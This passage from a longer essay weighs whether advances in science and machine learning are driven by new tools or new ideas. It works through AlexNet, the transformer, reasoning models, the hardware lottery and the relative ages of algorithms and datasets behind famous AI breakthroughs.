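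Both studies mostly concern AI as a tool that people direct, and Hao and colleagues describe their evidence on large language models as preliminary. AI systems that conduct research themselves could have a different effect on the range of topics studied.

### Why a cheaper tool can widen one field and narrow another

Lower prices and looser licences gave tools to people who previously couldn't afford or obtain them, and those people sometimes had different questions. This is probably why research using the mice and the satellite images became more varied. AI seems to have had a different effect because it helps much more with some questions than with others. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used it disproportionately in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference.

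Suppose a biologist can study either of two proteins, one with a large public database and one with none, and a paper on either takes twelve months. If AI cuts the work on the first protein to four months and leaves the second at twelve, she can write three papers on the first in the time one on the second takes, so she has a strong reason to switch to the first. If a tool cut both to four months, she would have no new reason to prefer either, and she might try a third protein that had seemed too slow to study. A public database for the second protein would make AI useful there too, so the same tool might narrow a field at first and widen it later.

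The results differ partly because the researchers compared different groups. Nagaraj and colleagues tested whether Landsat users' research was more varied than that of earlier Landsat users, whereas Hao and colleagues tested whether AI users' research was less varied than that of non-users. Both can be true of the same tool, since Landsat papers could have become more varied after 1995 and still have been less varied than the rest of earth science.

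The Kinect study instead measured the range of each researcher's work. If ten researchers who each study a different topic all take up motion sensing as well, each one's range doubles, but the field gains only one topic, and half of its papers may now be on motion sensing.

### Ordinary research and revolutions

These studies mostly measure normal science. Mapping deforestation in one more country applies an existing method to a new case, and a keyword not previously linked to a particular research mouse may name another disease. Counts of papers and measures of variety would not distinguish such work from a change in a field's basic concepts.

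Revolutions are also too rare to show up in averages. If one paper in a million started a revolution, we would expect 0.024 revolutionary papers among the 24,000 Landsat papers that Nagaraj and colleagues studied. If a tool made revolutionary papers ten times as likely, the expected number would rise to 0.24, and the most likely number would still be zero.

A revolution could even reduce the measured effect by spreading to the comparison group. If work with Cre-lox mice had changed how biologists think about genes, researchers who used knockout mice would have changed their work too. The method would then have subtracted that change as if it were unrelated to the Cre-lox agreement.

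None of the three natural experiments compares the effect of a new idea with that of a new tool, either. That would require an idea to reach some scientists and not others for reasons unrelated to their work, which rarely happens because anyone who reads a published idea can use it. Soviet mathematics might provide such a case, since Western mathematicians saw some of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

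## Case histories of machine learning's major shifts

An image-recognition contest in 2012 came fairly close to a natural experiment on a new idea. Every team had the same training photographs and could buy the same processors, but their algorithms differed. A program could suggest five labels for each test photograph and failed if none was correct. A neural network called AlexNet failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, and the runner-up failed on 26.2 per cent. By 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on networks of the same type, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

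Most histories of current AI treat this as a turning point. They usually add the transformer in 2017 and, since 2024, the "reasoning models" that work through a problem in steps before answering. All three can plausibly be read as either tool-driven or idea-driven, and the tests of timing, substitution and content don't always give the same result.

### What went into AlexNet

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner detects it everywhere. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which takes 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights. Connecting each of the layer's 290,400 units separately to all 150,528 numbers in the image would have taken about 44 billion weights.

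Neither deep convolutional networks nor backpropagation was new in 2012. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the networks to 1982 and their combination with backpropagation to 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one. By then, researchers had invented backpropagation at least three times. LeCun's networks at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But they did poorly on larger and more complicated images, and many researchers moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin.

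The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who wanted pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut that to about two years. In 2009 Li's group released ImageNet, with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. The annual contest she started in 2010 used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

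The processors came from the games industry. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that lets programmers run ordinary calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Demand was weak, and downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, put these parts together with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two gaming cards, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Each run took five or six days. The network had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as one LeCun described in 1998, and was too big to fit in one card's memory.

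The three also used some recent tricks, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Each unit output the sum of its weighted inputs if that was positive and zero otherwise. In a small test, a network with such units reached a given error six times as fast as one with the usual S-shaped function. Dropout switched off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. Without it, the network fitted its training images too closely.

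Applied strictly, the timing test would count AlexNet as idea-driven because of a single training technique, dropout, which Hinton's group described only in 2012, three years after ImageNet. The substitution test makes that hard to believe, because a Swiss group's convolutional network, DanNet, also ran on GPUs and began winning image contests in 2011, before dropout had appeared in print. The design choices whose effects Krizhevsky and colleagues measured also made only small differences. One way of normalising the units' outputs cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, and a change in how the network summarised neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3. They gave no such figure for dropout, which probably mattered more.

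The winning figure also slightly overstates how well a single network performed, because it came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. Five networks without that extra training, averaged together, had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, and a single network had 18.2 per cent. The single network still beat the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers, by eight points.

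### Why both readings fit

If we compare AlexNet with its rivals, the idea seems to deserve the credit. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and the best error fell only from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent. By 2012 the ImageNet dataset had been available for three years, but the most widely used methods had improved little with it.

Comparing AlexNet with LeCun's earlier networks suggests that the tools were decisive. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of LeCun's 1989 network. They conclude that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computing, "not because of any major intellectual advancement". In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks but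 called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

Both comparisons are sound. Large datasets improved the older methods only a little, and convolutional networks did badly on complicated images without large datasets and fast processors. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. When an effect comes almost entirely from an interaction, nobody can say what share each factor contributed, just as nobody can say what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

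Some of the ingredients were easier to replace than others. Hooker mentions a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Conventional processors could do the work, but few laboratories could afford enough of them, so GPUs seem to have mattered largely because they let more people do the research, much as cheaper satellite images did in earth science. ImageNet was not necessary everywhere either. In 2009 Hinton's group had trained a network on GPUs to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him.

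The better argument for the idea reading is that somebody had to be ready to use the tools. Between 1976 and 1986 Hinton worked at four institutions because he had trouble finding one that wanted research on neural networks. As late as about 2012 a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. If everyone had given up in the 1990s, years might have passed before anyone combined the data and the processors. That makes the commitment of a small community necessary, though probably not Hinton's in particular, since the Swiss group had a similar network running a year earlier.

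The sceptics' doubts were reasonable given the evidence available in 2005. Neural networks could read cheques but failed on complicated photographs, and nobody knew how much data they would need.

The content test gives different answers for different communities. Most vision researchers had assumed that people must design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterwards, so a vision specialist who left in 2005 would have come back to a different subject. But when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reread LeCun's 1989 paper in 2022, he found that everything in it "reads remarkably familiar, except it is smaller". After 33 years, people who already worked on neural networks had better instruments but much the same concepts,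 which is roughly what Parker found in neuroscience.

### Contests and the standard of success

Most computer vision researchers adopted AlexNet's approach in about two years, far faster than astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory. Part of the reason is that AI researchers tend to settle arguments by contest, a habit that Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from the history of AI research, traced to the US military's research agency, DARPA.

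Until the 1980s DARPA gave large grants to a few famous researchers and hardly checked the results. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed that teams working on speech recognition should compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard, with the grant going to the most accurate. The first contest, in 1987, was between a system that followed hand-written rules and a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, and the following year, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

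This looks like a smaller version of what happened in 2012. In a contest with a single score, an unpopular method can win even if no one yet accepts its principles. But contests can't explain why the shift came in 2012, because other methods had been winning them for 25 years. Koch and Peterson also counted publications, using about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on the main alternatives stayed flat and so shrank as a share of a growing field.

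Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the standard of success also changed. Neural networks tend to do worse than simpler methods when examples are scarce and better when they are plentiful. Suppose one method scores 80 per cent after a thousand examples and 85 after a million, while another scores 60 and then 95. Which method is better depends on how many examples people decide a fair test should provide. Dotan and Milli compare this to Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms bring their own standards, though the comparison doesn't require words to have changed their meaning.

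Dotan and Milli also ask why the ImageNet contest mattered so much when neural networks had already won other contests. Its main predecessor had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet's contest had 1,000 classes and about 1.46 million images. A win on that scale suggested that more data and computing would keep helping. Before 2012, the compute used for notable results had doubled about every two years, and for several years afterwards it doubled every three or four months. They point out that having GPUs doesn't oblige anyone to ignore electricity use, privacy or the concentration of power when judging progress.

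They are right about that, but I think they go too far when they say the contest was set up to favour deep learning. Li set its rules without neural networks in mind, and a rival method won it twice. After 2012, researchers gave this sort of test more weight. For example, Koch and Peterson note that papers used to include learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, but now mostly include tables of accuracy alone.

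### The transformer

By 2016 neural networks had also taken over machine translation. Most of them were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary as a list of numbers. The summary after the fiftieth word depends on the one after the forty-ninth, so the network has to compute them in order. This leaves much of a GPU idle, because GPUs get their speed from parallel calculation.

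Researchers had already added attention to these networks so that the networks could use particular words directly instead of relying on the summary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention and removed the recurrent part.

Their network, the transformer, turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Take the word "it" in "Mary dropped the vase and it broke". The network multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the scores are 2 for "vase", 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "dropped", and ignore the other words. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by the total. The weights are then 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the new description of "it" is a mixture of the three words' values in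 those proportions. For a whole sentence at once, the rule is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V,

where Q, K and V are tables with one row for each word and d is the length of a query. Longer queries produce larger scores, which would push nearly all the weight onto one word and leave training with almost no slope to follow. Dividing by √d prevents this. The first transformer did the whole operation eight times side by side in each layer, with different learned weights. It also added a signal for each word's position, because otherwise attention could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

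The attention score for each pair of words does not depend on any other score, so a GPU can compute all 2,500 scores for a fifty-word sentence at the same time, whereas a recurrent network needs fifty consecutive steps. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 5,000-word text has 25 million pairs.

Vaswani and colleagues deliberately designed the Transformer to suit the hardware. They gave recurrence's step-by-step computation, which limits parallel processing, as a reason for dropping it. They also compared queries with keys by dot product rather than by the older additive method, partly because dot products could use existing, highly optimized matrix multiplication code.

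The first models used little compute. The smaller one trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the larger trained for three and a half days and used 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The largest training runs in 2025 used about 10²⁶ operations, roughly four million times as many as the larger model. The larger model scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of networks that had together used more than three times as much compute. The smaller model scored 38.1 in English-to-French translation, below several models that used more compute and scored over 40.

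Judged by timing, the transformer is the most clearly idea-driven of the three shifts. The translation data dated from 2014, the processors were on sale, and a laboratory with one such card could in principle have trained the smaller model in four days. The missing piece was the decision to do without recurrence. The transformer gets less credit under the substitution test, because other groups were trying to remove the same bottleneck. One convolutional design, ConvS2S, also processed all the words of a sentence in parallel. It scored 25.2 on English-to-German translation with about three times the compute of the smaller transformer, which scored 27.3. Without the transformer, researchers would probably have had a parallel but less efficient design. Experiments that retrain both designs could show how much that would have mattered at larger scales.

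Still, the transformer was an idea about how to use a tool, hardware that does many calculations at once. On a machine that did one calculation at a time, it would have lost much of its advantage, and researchers would have had less reason to look for it.

The result of the content test depends on which change counts as the shift. Any translation researcher in 2017 could follow "Attention Is All You Need", which used familiar parts and a familiar measure of translation quality. The larger change came when developers trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text and then used one model for many tasks. That required text from the web and far more computing power than the paper's eight GPUs. The architecture seems to have caused the improvement in translation, but to have been only one of several causes of large language models.

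### Reasoning models

A language model first learns a great deal by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Since 2024, developers have added much more reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes the usual method. The model gets a task with a clear correct answer, such as a proof or a piece of code, and writes out its working and a solution. A program checks the solution. Training then adjusts the weights so that whatever led to correct solutions becomes more likely, and the model tries again. Because no person has to grade the attempts, developers can run an enormous number of them. The article attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this method.

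It only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 1 per cent of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47 per cent,

so there will often be something to reward. Now suppose an untrained network picks words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It would produce a particular ten-word answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, and even if a billion different answers were acceptable it would never earn a reward. Pretraining raises the success rate from practically nothing to something that trial and error can improve.

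On the timing test, the pretrained model was the last ingredient of reasoning models to arrive. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto had described one of the main reinforcement learning algorithms in the 1980s, and mathematics problems with known answers are much older. Since ingredients are classified by their role, the pretrained model counts as a tool here. This would make the shift to reasoning models tool-driven, with a tool that came out of the previous two shifts.

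The evidence is weaker here than for AlexNet. The large pretrained model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but the first prominent reasoning models came four years later. Either GPT-3 was too weak to learn to reason, or nobody had yet worked out the right way to train it. Researchers could test this by applying the current training method to a model from that period. If it worked well, the missing ingredient would have been an idea.

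Reinforcement learning has also worked without human examples. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself and beat the leading chess engine. Even random players sometimes win games like chess, so a learner gets rewards from the start. David Silver, who led that work, has raised over a billion dollars for a company that aims to do without human data more generally. If he succeeds, pretraining will look like one of several routes to reasoning.

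Reinforcement learning has changed how developers improve a model more than it has changed their concepts. Most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning refines how the model uses it. Someone who left the field in 2020 would recognise both techniques, but might be surprised that the time a model spends on an answer has become one of the main things developers try to increase. This at least gives researchers a new question to work on.

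### Sutton's lesson and Hooker's lottery

Many people read Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument that tools drive progress in machine learning. Sutton concludes that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023, *First Tragedy, then Parse*). He argues that researchers who build human knowledge into a program may get a quick improvement. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

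The history of machine translation supports much of this. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers that his system kept improving as its training text grew past a trillion words. The system relied on counts of short word sequences and used no grammar. Researchers spent the next decade trying to add syntax and meaning to such systems, but Saphra and colleagues find that this work produced no lasting inventions based on either.

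But the same history also shows the limits of scale without a better idea. By 2007 Google was using two trillion words, comparable to the training data of a modern language model, and each doubling of the data brought about the same improvement. If a doubling adds half a point, five more points take ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much text. Neural networks then won the field's main contests within two years and replaced the older system at Google Translate in 2016. Counting runs of words and training neural networks are both general methods that use computation. Following Sutton's lesson would have kept a researcher in 2005 from writing grammar rules by hand, but I can't see how it would have led them to switch to neural networks.

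Saphra and colleagues credit the hardware with this change, writing that GPUs "effectively introduced a new dominant paradigm" by creating conditions that suited neural networks. They note Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm also shapes the development of new tools. In 2013, researchers revived an architecture from 1997 in which one network encodes a sentence and another decodes it into a second language.

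Hooker agrees with Sutton that hardware has often determined which ideas succeeded, but doubts that they succeeded on merit. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s moved data to and from memory through one narrow channel, which made the large multiplications in a neural network very slow. Several groups built special chips for such networks, but without a consumer market they could not pay for new versions. The video game market eventually funded suitable processors. People who believed in neural networks had known since the early 1980s that they needed massively parallel machines, but had lacked the hardware.

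That is good evidence that hardware can delay an idea, but it is harder to show that hardware has kept a better idea from succeeding. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects from unfamiliar angles. It runs reasonably well on conventional processors but very badly on GPUs, which explains why few people have tested it at scale. Whether it would have outperformed its rivals is unknown, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one word after another.

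Since 2012, successful machine learning methods have also influenced chip design. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that customers already use. The success of neural networks led companies to build processors specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers, which then made some later designs much cheaper to try than others.

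In the same essay, Hooker doubted that making networks bigger would keep producing worthwhile gains for much longer. Between two versions of the Inception image classifier, the number of weights almost doubled, but accuracy rose only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. She compared the approach to building a ladder to the moon. Her forecast has so far been poor for language models, since developers kept getting better models from larger training runs, and Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. However, some of the improvement attributed to scale came from changes of method, such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which is closer to what she recommended.

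### Ages and landmarks

Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, calls the years from AlexNet in 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". His account resembles the more moderate version of Dyson's view, in which idea-driven and tool-driven periods alternate.

The dates fit Sutskever's description loosely. His age of research opens with AlexNet, the shift with the strongest case for being tool-driven, whose inventors wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". That age also includes years when compute was doubling every few months. Reasoning models, which depended on a new way of training, arrived in the middle of his age of scaling. His labels probably describe what ambitious researchers thought was worth their time better than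 what caused the progress. He also has a stake in the matter, since he left OpenAI to run a laboratory that is betting on new research.

The choice of landmarks can determine whether machine learning's revolutions look tool-driven or idea-driven before anyone examines a case. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander listed the discoveries that led to current language models in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Every item is a method or a type of model, so anyone who counted from this list would conclude that machine learning's revolutions were all idea-driven.

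Another, equally accurate list of the same years could include the GPU in 1999, Mechanical Turk in the mid-2000s, CUDA in 2006, ImageNet in 2009, and the later chips specialised for neural networks. By that list, every revolution would count as tool-driven.

Alexander was not trying to answer this question. He wanted to know how long a new paradigm would take if AI needed one, and for that he used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One way to write it is

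chance that the wait exceeds x more years = t ÷ (t + x),

where t is the number of years since the last comparable advance. The transformer was nine years old, so there is an even chance of another such advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. The choice of landmark matters here too. If reasoning models count as an advance of the same size, t is two, and the 25 per cent point is only eight months away.

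A fairer list would come from a rule fixed before anyone looked at causes. Koch and Peterson's publication counts are a start, because a statistical model identified the years when the rate of papers changed, and 2013 stands out without relying on anyone's memory of AlexNet. But they searched for the names of methods, so a new processor or dataset could appear only through the method that used it. Another possible rule would be to include large jumps in benchmark scores. AlexNet would easily qualify, with an error almost eleven points below the runner-up's, but the transformer might not, since it improved the best English-to-German translation score by two points.

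## How long algorithms and datasets waited for breakthroughs

Another way to find out what held up a breakthrough is to date its parts and see which was newest. The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross did this in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* for six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
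|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout, which searches through possible moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web and news | 0 |
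| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet names objects in photographs | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet's contest images | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games as well as people | Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action | 23 | A collection of over fifty Atari games | 2 |

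The average ages are

The six breakthroughs came an average of about 18.2 years after the algorithms they used and about 2.7 years after the datasets. The individual intervals were 10, 14, 17, 20, 25 and 23 years for the algorithms, and 3, 6, 0, 1, 4 and 2 years for the datasets.

Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the limiting factor. On this hypothesis, usable algorithms are published years before anyone assembles the right examples. He thought that prioritizing datasets might make breakthroughs come ten times faster.

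Face detection gives him some support. According to HLF Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros pointed out that three algorithms had solved the problem about equally well. Efros thought the real advance was including photographs without faces in the training examples. So the algorithms were interchangeable, as the data hypothesis predicts. But photographs without faces had always been plentiful, and researchers had lacked the idea of using them.

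### Which ancestor to date

In five of the six cases, Wissner-Gross dated an ancestor of the algorithm that the system used. He dated the data more strictly. He counted Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, although their sources included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971. If he had dated the documents as he dated the algorithms, they would have been ten to forty years old.

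The age of GoogLeNet's algorithm in 2014 depends on which ancestor it is dated from. It was 25 years old if dated from LeCun's 1989 network, 16 from a larger 1998 network, two from AlexNet (2012), and one from a design called Network in Network (2013). Dating it from either of the last two makes it newer than the dataset, which was four years old. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet as a logical culmination of Network in Network.

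GoogLeNet added a way to save computation. Each of its blocks applies filters of several sizes side by side, and the large filters require many multiplications. In one block, the input has 192 numbers at each position, and applying 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels directly would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 multiplications per position. GoogLeNet first condenses the 192 numbers to 16, which takes 192 × 16 = 3,072 multiplications. The filters then take 5 × 5 × 16 × 32 = 12,800, so the total is about a tenth as many. The whole network had a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet.

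Among contest winners that used no outside data, the error fell from 16.4 per cent in 2012 to 11.7 in 2013 and 6.67 in 2014. ImageNet made this progress possible, but the dataset had not changed, so it can't explain why the error more than halved. Szegedy and colleagues, who had an obvious interest in the conclusion, credited most of the field's recent progress to new ideas and architectures. Part of the 2014 improvement came from averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph. But a single network using one crop of each photograph had an error of 10.07 per cent, compared with 18.2 for a single AlexNet.

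The Atari case is similar. DeepMind had published a version of Q-learning that used a deep network to estimate the values in 2013. If the algorithm is dated from then, it is as old as the dataset of games. The games are also an unusual dataset, because the program produced its own examples by playing them.

### Old algorithms and new data without a breakthrough

Looking only at famous successes can't show whether the ages of their algorithms and datasets are unusual. The program that won the ImageNet contest in 2011 used a support vector machine, whose standard form dates from 1995, and contest data first released in 2010. Its algorithm was therefore 16 years old and its dataset one year old. These ages are close to Wissner-Gross's averages, but the program improved only slightly on the previous year's winner.

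One comparison proves little, but there are reasons to expect breakthroughs in general to combine a fairly new dataset with a fairly old algorithm. Researchers release new datasets constantly and rarely invent new families of algorithm, so almost any AI system will fit this pattern. Publicity adds to the effect, because breakthroughs attract attention when a system beats a recognised test, and people tend to design tests that are slightly too hard for current systems. Some teams also collect data only once they have a method that needs it. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its result, so the text may have come last only because nobody there had needed it sooner.

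The table leaves out hardware. Manufacturers release new processors every year or two, so the processor would usually be the newest part, and the same reasoning would make hardware the limiting factor. That may be right for Deep Blue. An earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, and IBM roughly doubled its speed and improved how it judged positions for the rematch. Google's translation data also needed unusual hardware. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes spreading the work over many machines to process two trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The largest model stored up to 300 billion word sequences.

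### Morris's four sources of data

Jack Morris, a machine learning researcher, made a related argument about language models in a 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He named four breakthroughs and said that each let models learn from a new source of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, and the transformer used web text. Training on human feedback, which he dated to 2022, used people's ratings of a model's answers. Reasoning models used automatic verifiers, such as calculators and compilers.

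Morris argued that the methods were old. He said that the way models learn to predict text dates to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and that the reinforcement learning in the two most recent breakthroughs dates to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms from 1992. He expected the next shift to come from another new source of data, perhaps video or robots' sensors.

Morris's dates favour data even more than Wissner-Gross's do. He dated each source from its first use at scale, which is the breakthrough itself, so the data can never be older than the breakthrough. But some sources were available much earlier. Programmers had compilers in the 1950s, some forty years before policy-gradient methods, and people could have rated computer-written text at any time. Morris also described the methods as having "unlocked" the data, which implies that the data were already there and the methods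 were missing.

The missing part for verifiers was probably a pretrained model good enough to earn some reward. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) calls that step substantially a data breakthrough too. This stretches the category, since almost any improvement in a model that learned from data could then count as data.

The same essay gives Morris better support by comparing two models. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which the essay attributes mostly to training data that more closely resembles the tasks used to test models. The essay offers no detailed measurements but proposes a good experiment, training old and new designs on both old and new data.

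*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of that experiment. It tested combinations of model designs from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest design to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, so it makes sense here, unlike with AlexNet, to ask how much each contributed.

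At this scale, better data mattered more. But most of the datasets were selected from the same web archive, and the newer ones were better largely because people had found better ways to choose pages, such as training a program to predict which pages would improve a model. This improvement came from new methods, not a new source of data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also suggests that the newer designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't measure.

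The advantage of careful selection may shrink with scale too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of raw web text with training on five filtered subsets. For models with at least 330 million weights, the raw text gave the best results if training went on long enough. If that holds for much larger pools, filtering is partly a substitute for compute.

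### Web text before the transformer

Of Morris's cases, the transformer is the hardest for a data-first account to explain. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) turned its 2012 and 2013 crawls into 975 billion tokens of English, after deleting repeated lines. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 180 billion of them from Common Crawl. GPT-3's tokens were often only parts of words, so the gap in the amount of text was larger than the gap in token counts.

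Three years before the transformer, a public collection held more than three times as much text as GPT-3 was later trained on. In 2007, Google, which later developed the transformer, used about twice as much text as that collection held.

Buck and colleagues used their text to build a word-counting model like Google's, which predicts each word from at most the previous four. Adding it to an English-to-German translation system raised the BLEU score from 20.5 to 21.0. For English-to-Spanish, a model built from 50 million lines raised the score by 0.5 points on one test and 0.6 on another, while one built from 1.3 billion lines raised it by 1.9 and 1.1. More data helped, but a model that uses only the previous four words can't relate words across a paragraph, however much text it is built from.

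Here the order of Wissner-Gross's table reverses. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the web archive was twelve years old and the transformer was three.

A defender of the data hypothesis could choose other dates. GPT-3 used crawls from 2016 to 2019, the newest about a year old. Common Crawl dates its central role in AI only from 2019, when Google made a cleaned collection from one of its crawls. The first transformers were trained mainly on sources other than web crawls. Vaswani and colleagues trained theirs on standard translation data from 2014, including 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. BERT, a well-known transformer from 2018, was trained on Wikipedia and a 2015 collection of books, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

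These dates would matter if the later text was better in a way the 2013 text could not match. Cleaning may have made some difference, since GPT-3's developers found that lightly filtered crawls were worse than curated text. A direct test would be to train a model of GPT-3's design on the 2012 and 2013 crawls, cleaned with 2020 methods. If it performed about as well as GPT-3, then suitable text was already available by 2013.

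Making use of the text required more computing as well as a new architecture. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken the machine that trained the smaller of the original transformers more than 120 years. The transformer is a counterexample to the claim that data always arrive last, but the dates don't show how much was due to the new design and how much to cheaper computing.

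### Whether another architecture would have served

Morris's answer to this counterexample is that without transformers, researchers might have settled on LSTMs or state-space models, or found something else. An LSTM, introduced in 1997, is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in a running summary of its input. A state-space model also carries a running summary, but its form allows much of the training to run in parallel.

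His evidence is that one group spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as BERT on the same data. He took this as a hint that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. The result shows that more than one design can reach BERT's level. But the group knew that level was attainable, which nobody knew in 2016, and a year of adjustments is a lot of algorithmic work. Two designs can also perform equally well without either reaching the limit. The word-counting model of 2014 had plenty of web text but performed far worse than later transformers, so the data alone did not determine the result.

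Wissner-Gross wrote that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standardised examinations within a few years. Machines did learn to do both, but with a newer architecture and far more computing power. Nobody can tell from the dates alone whether an LSTM would have managed both.

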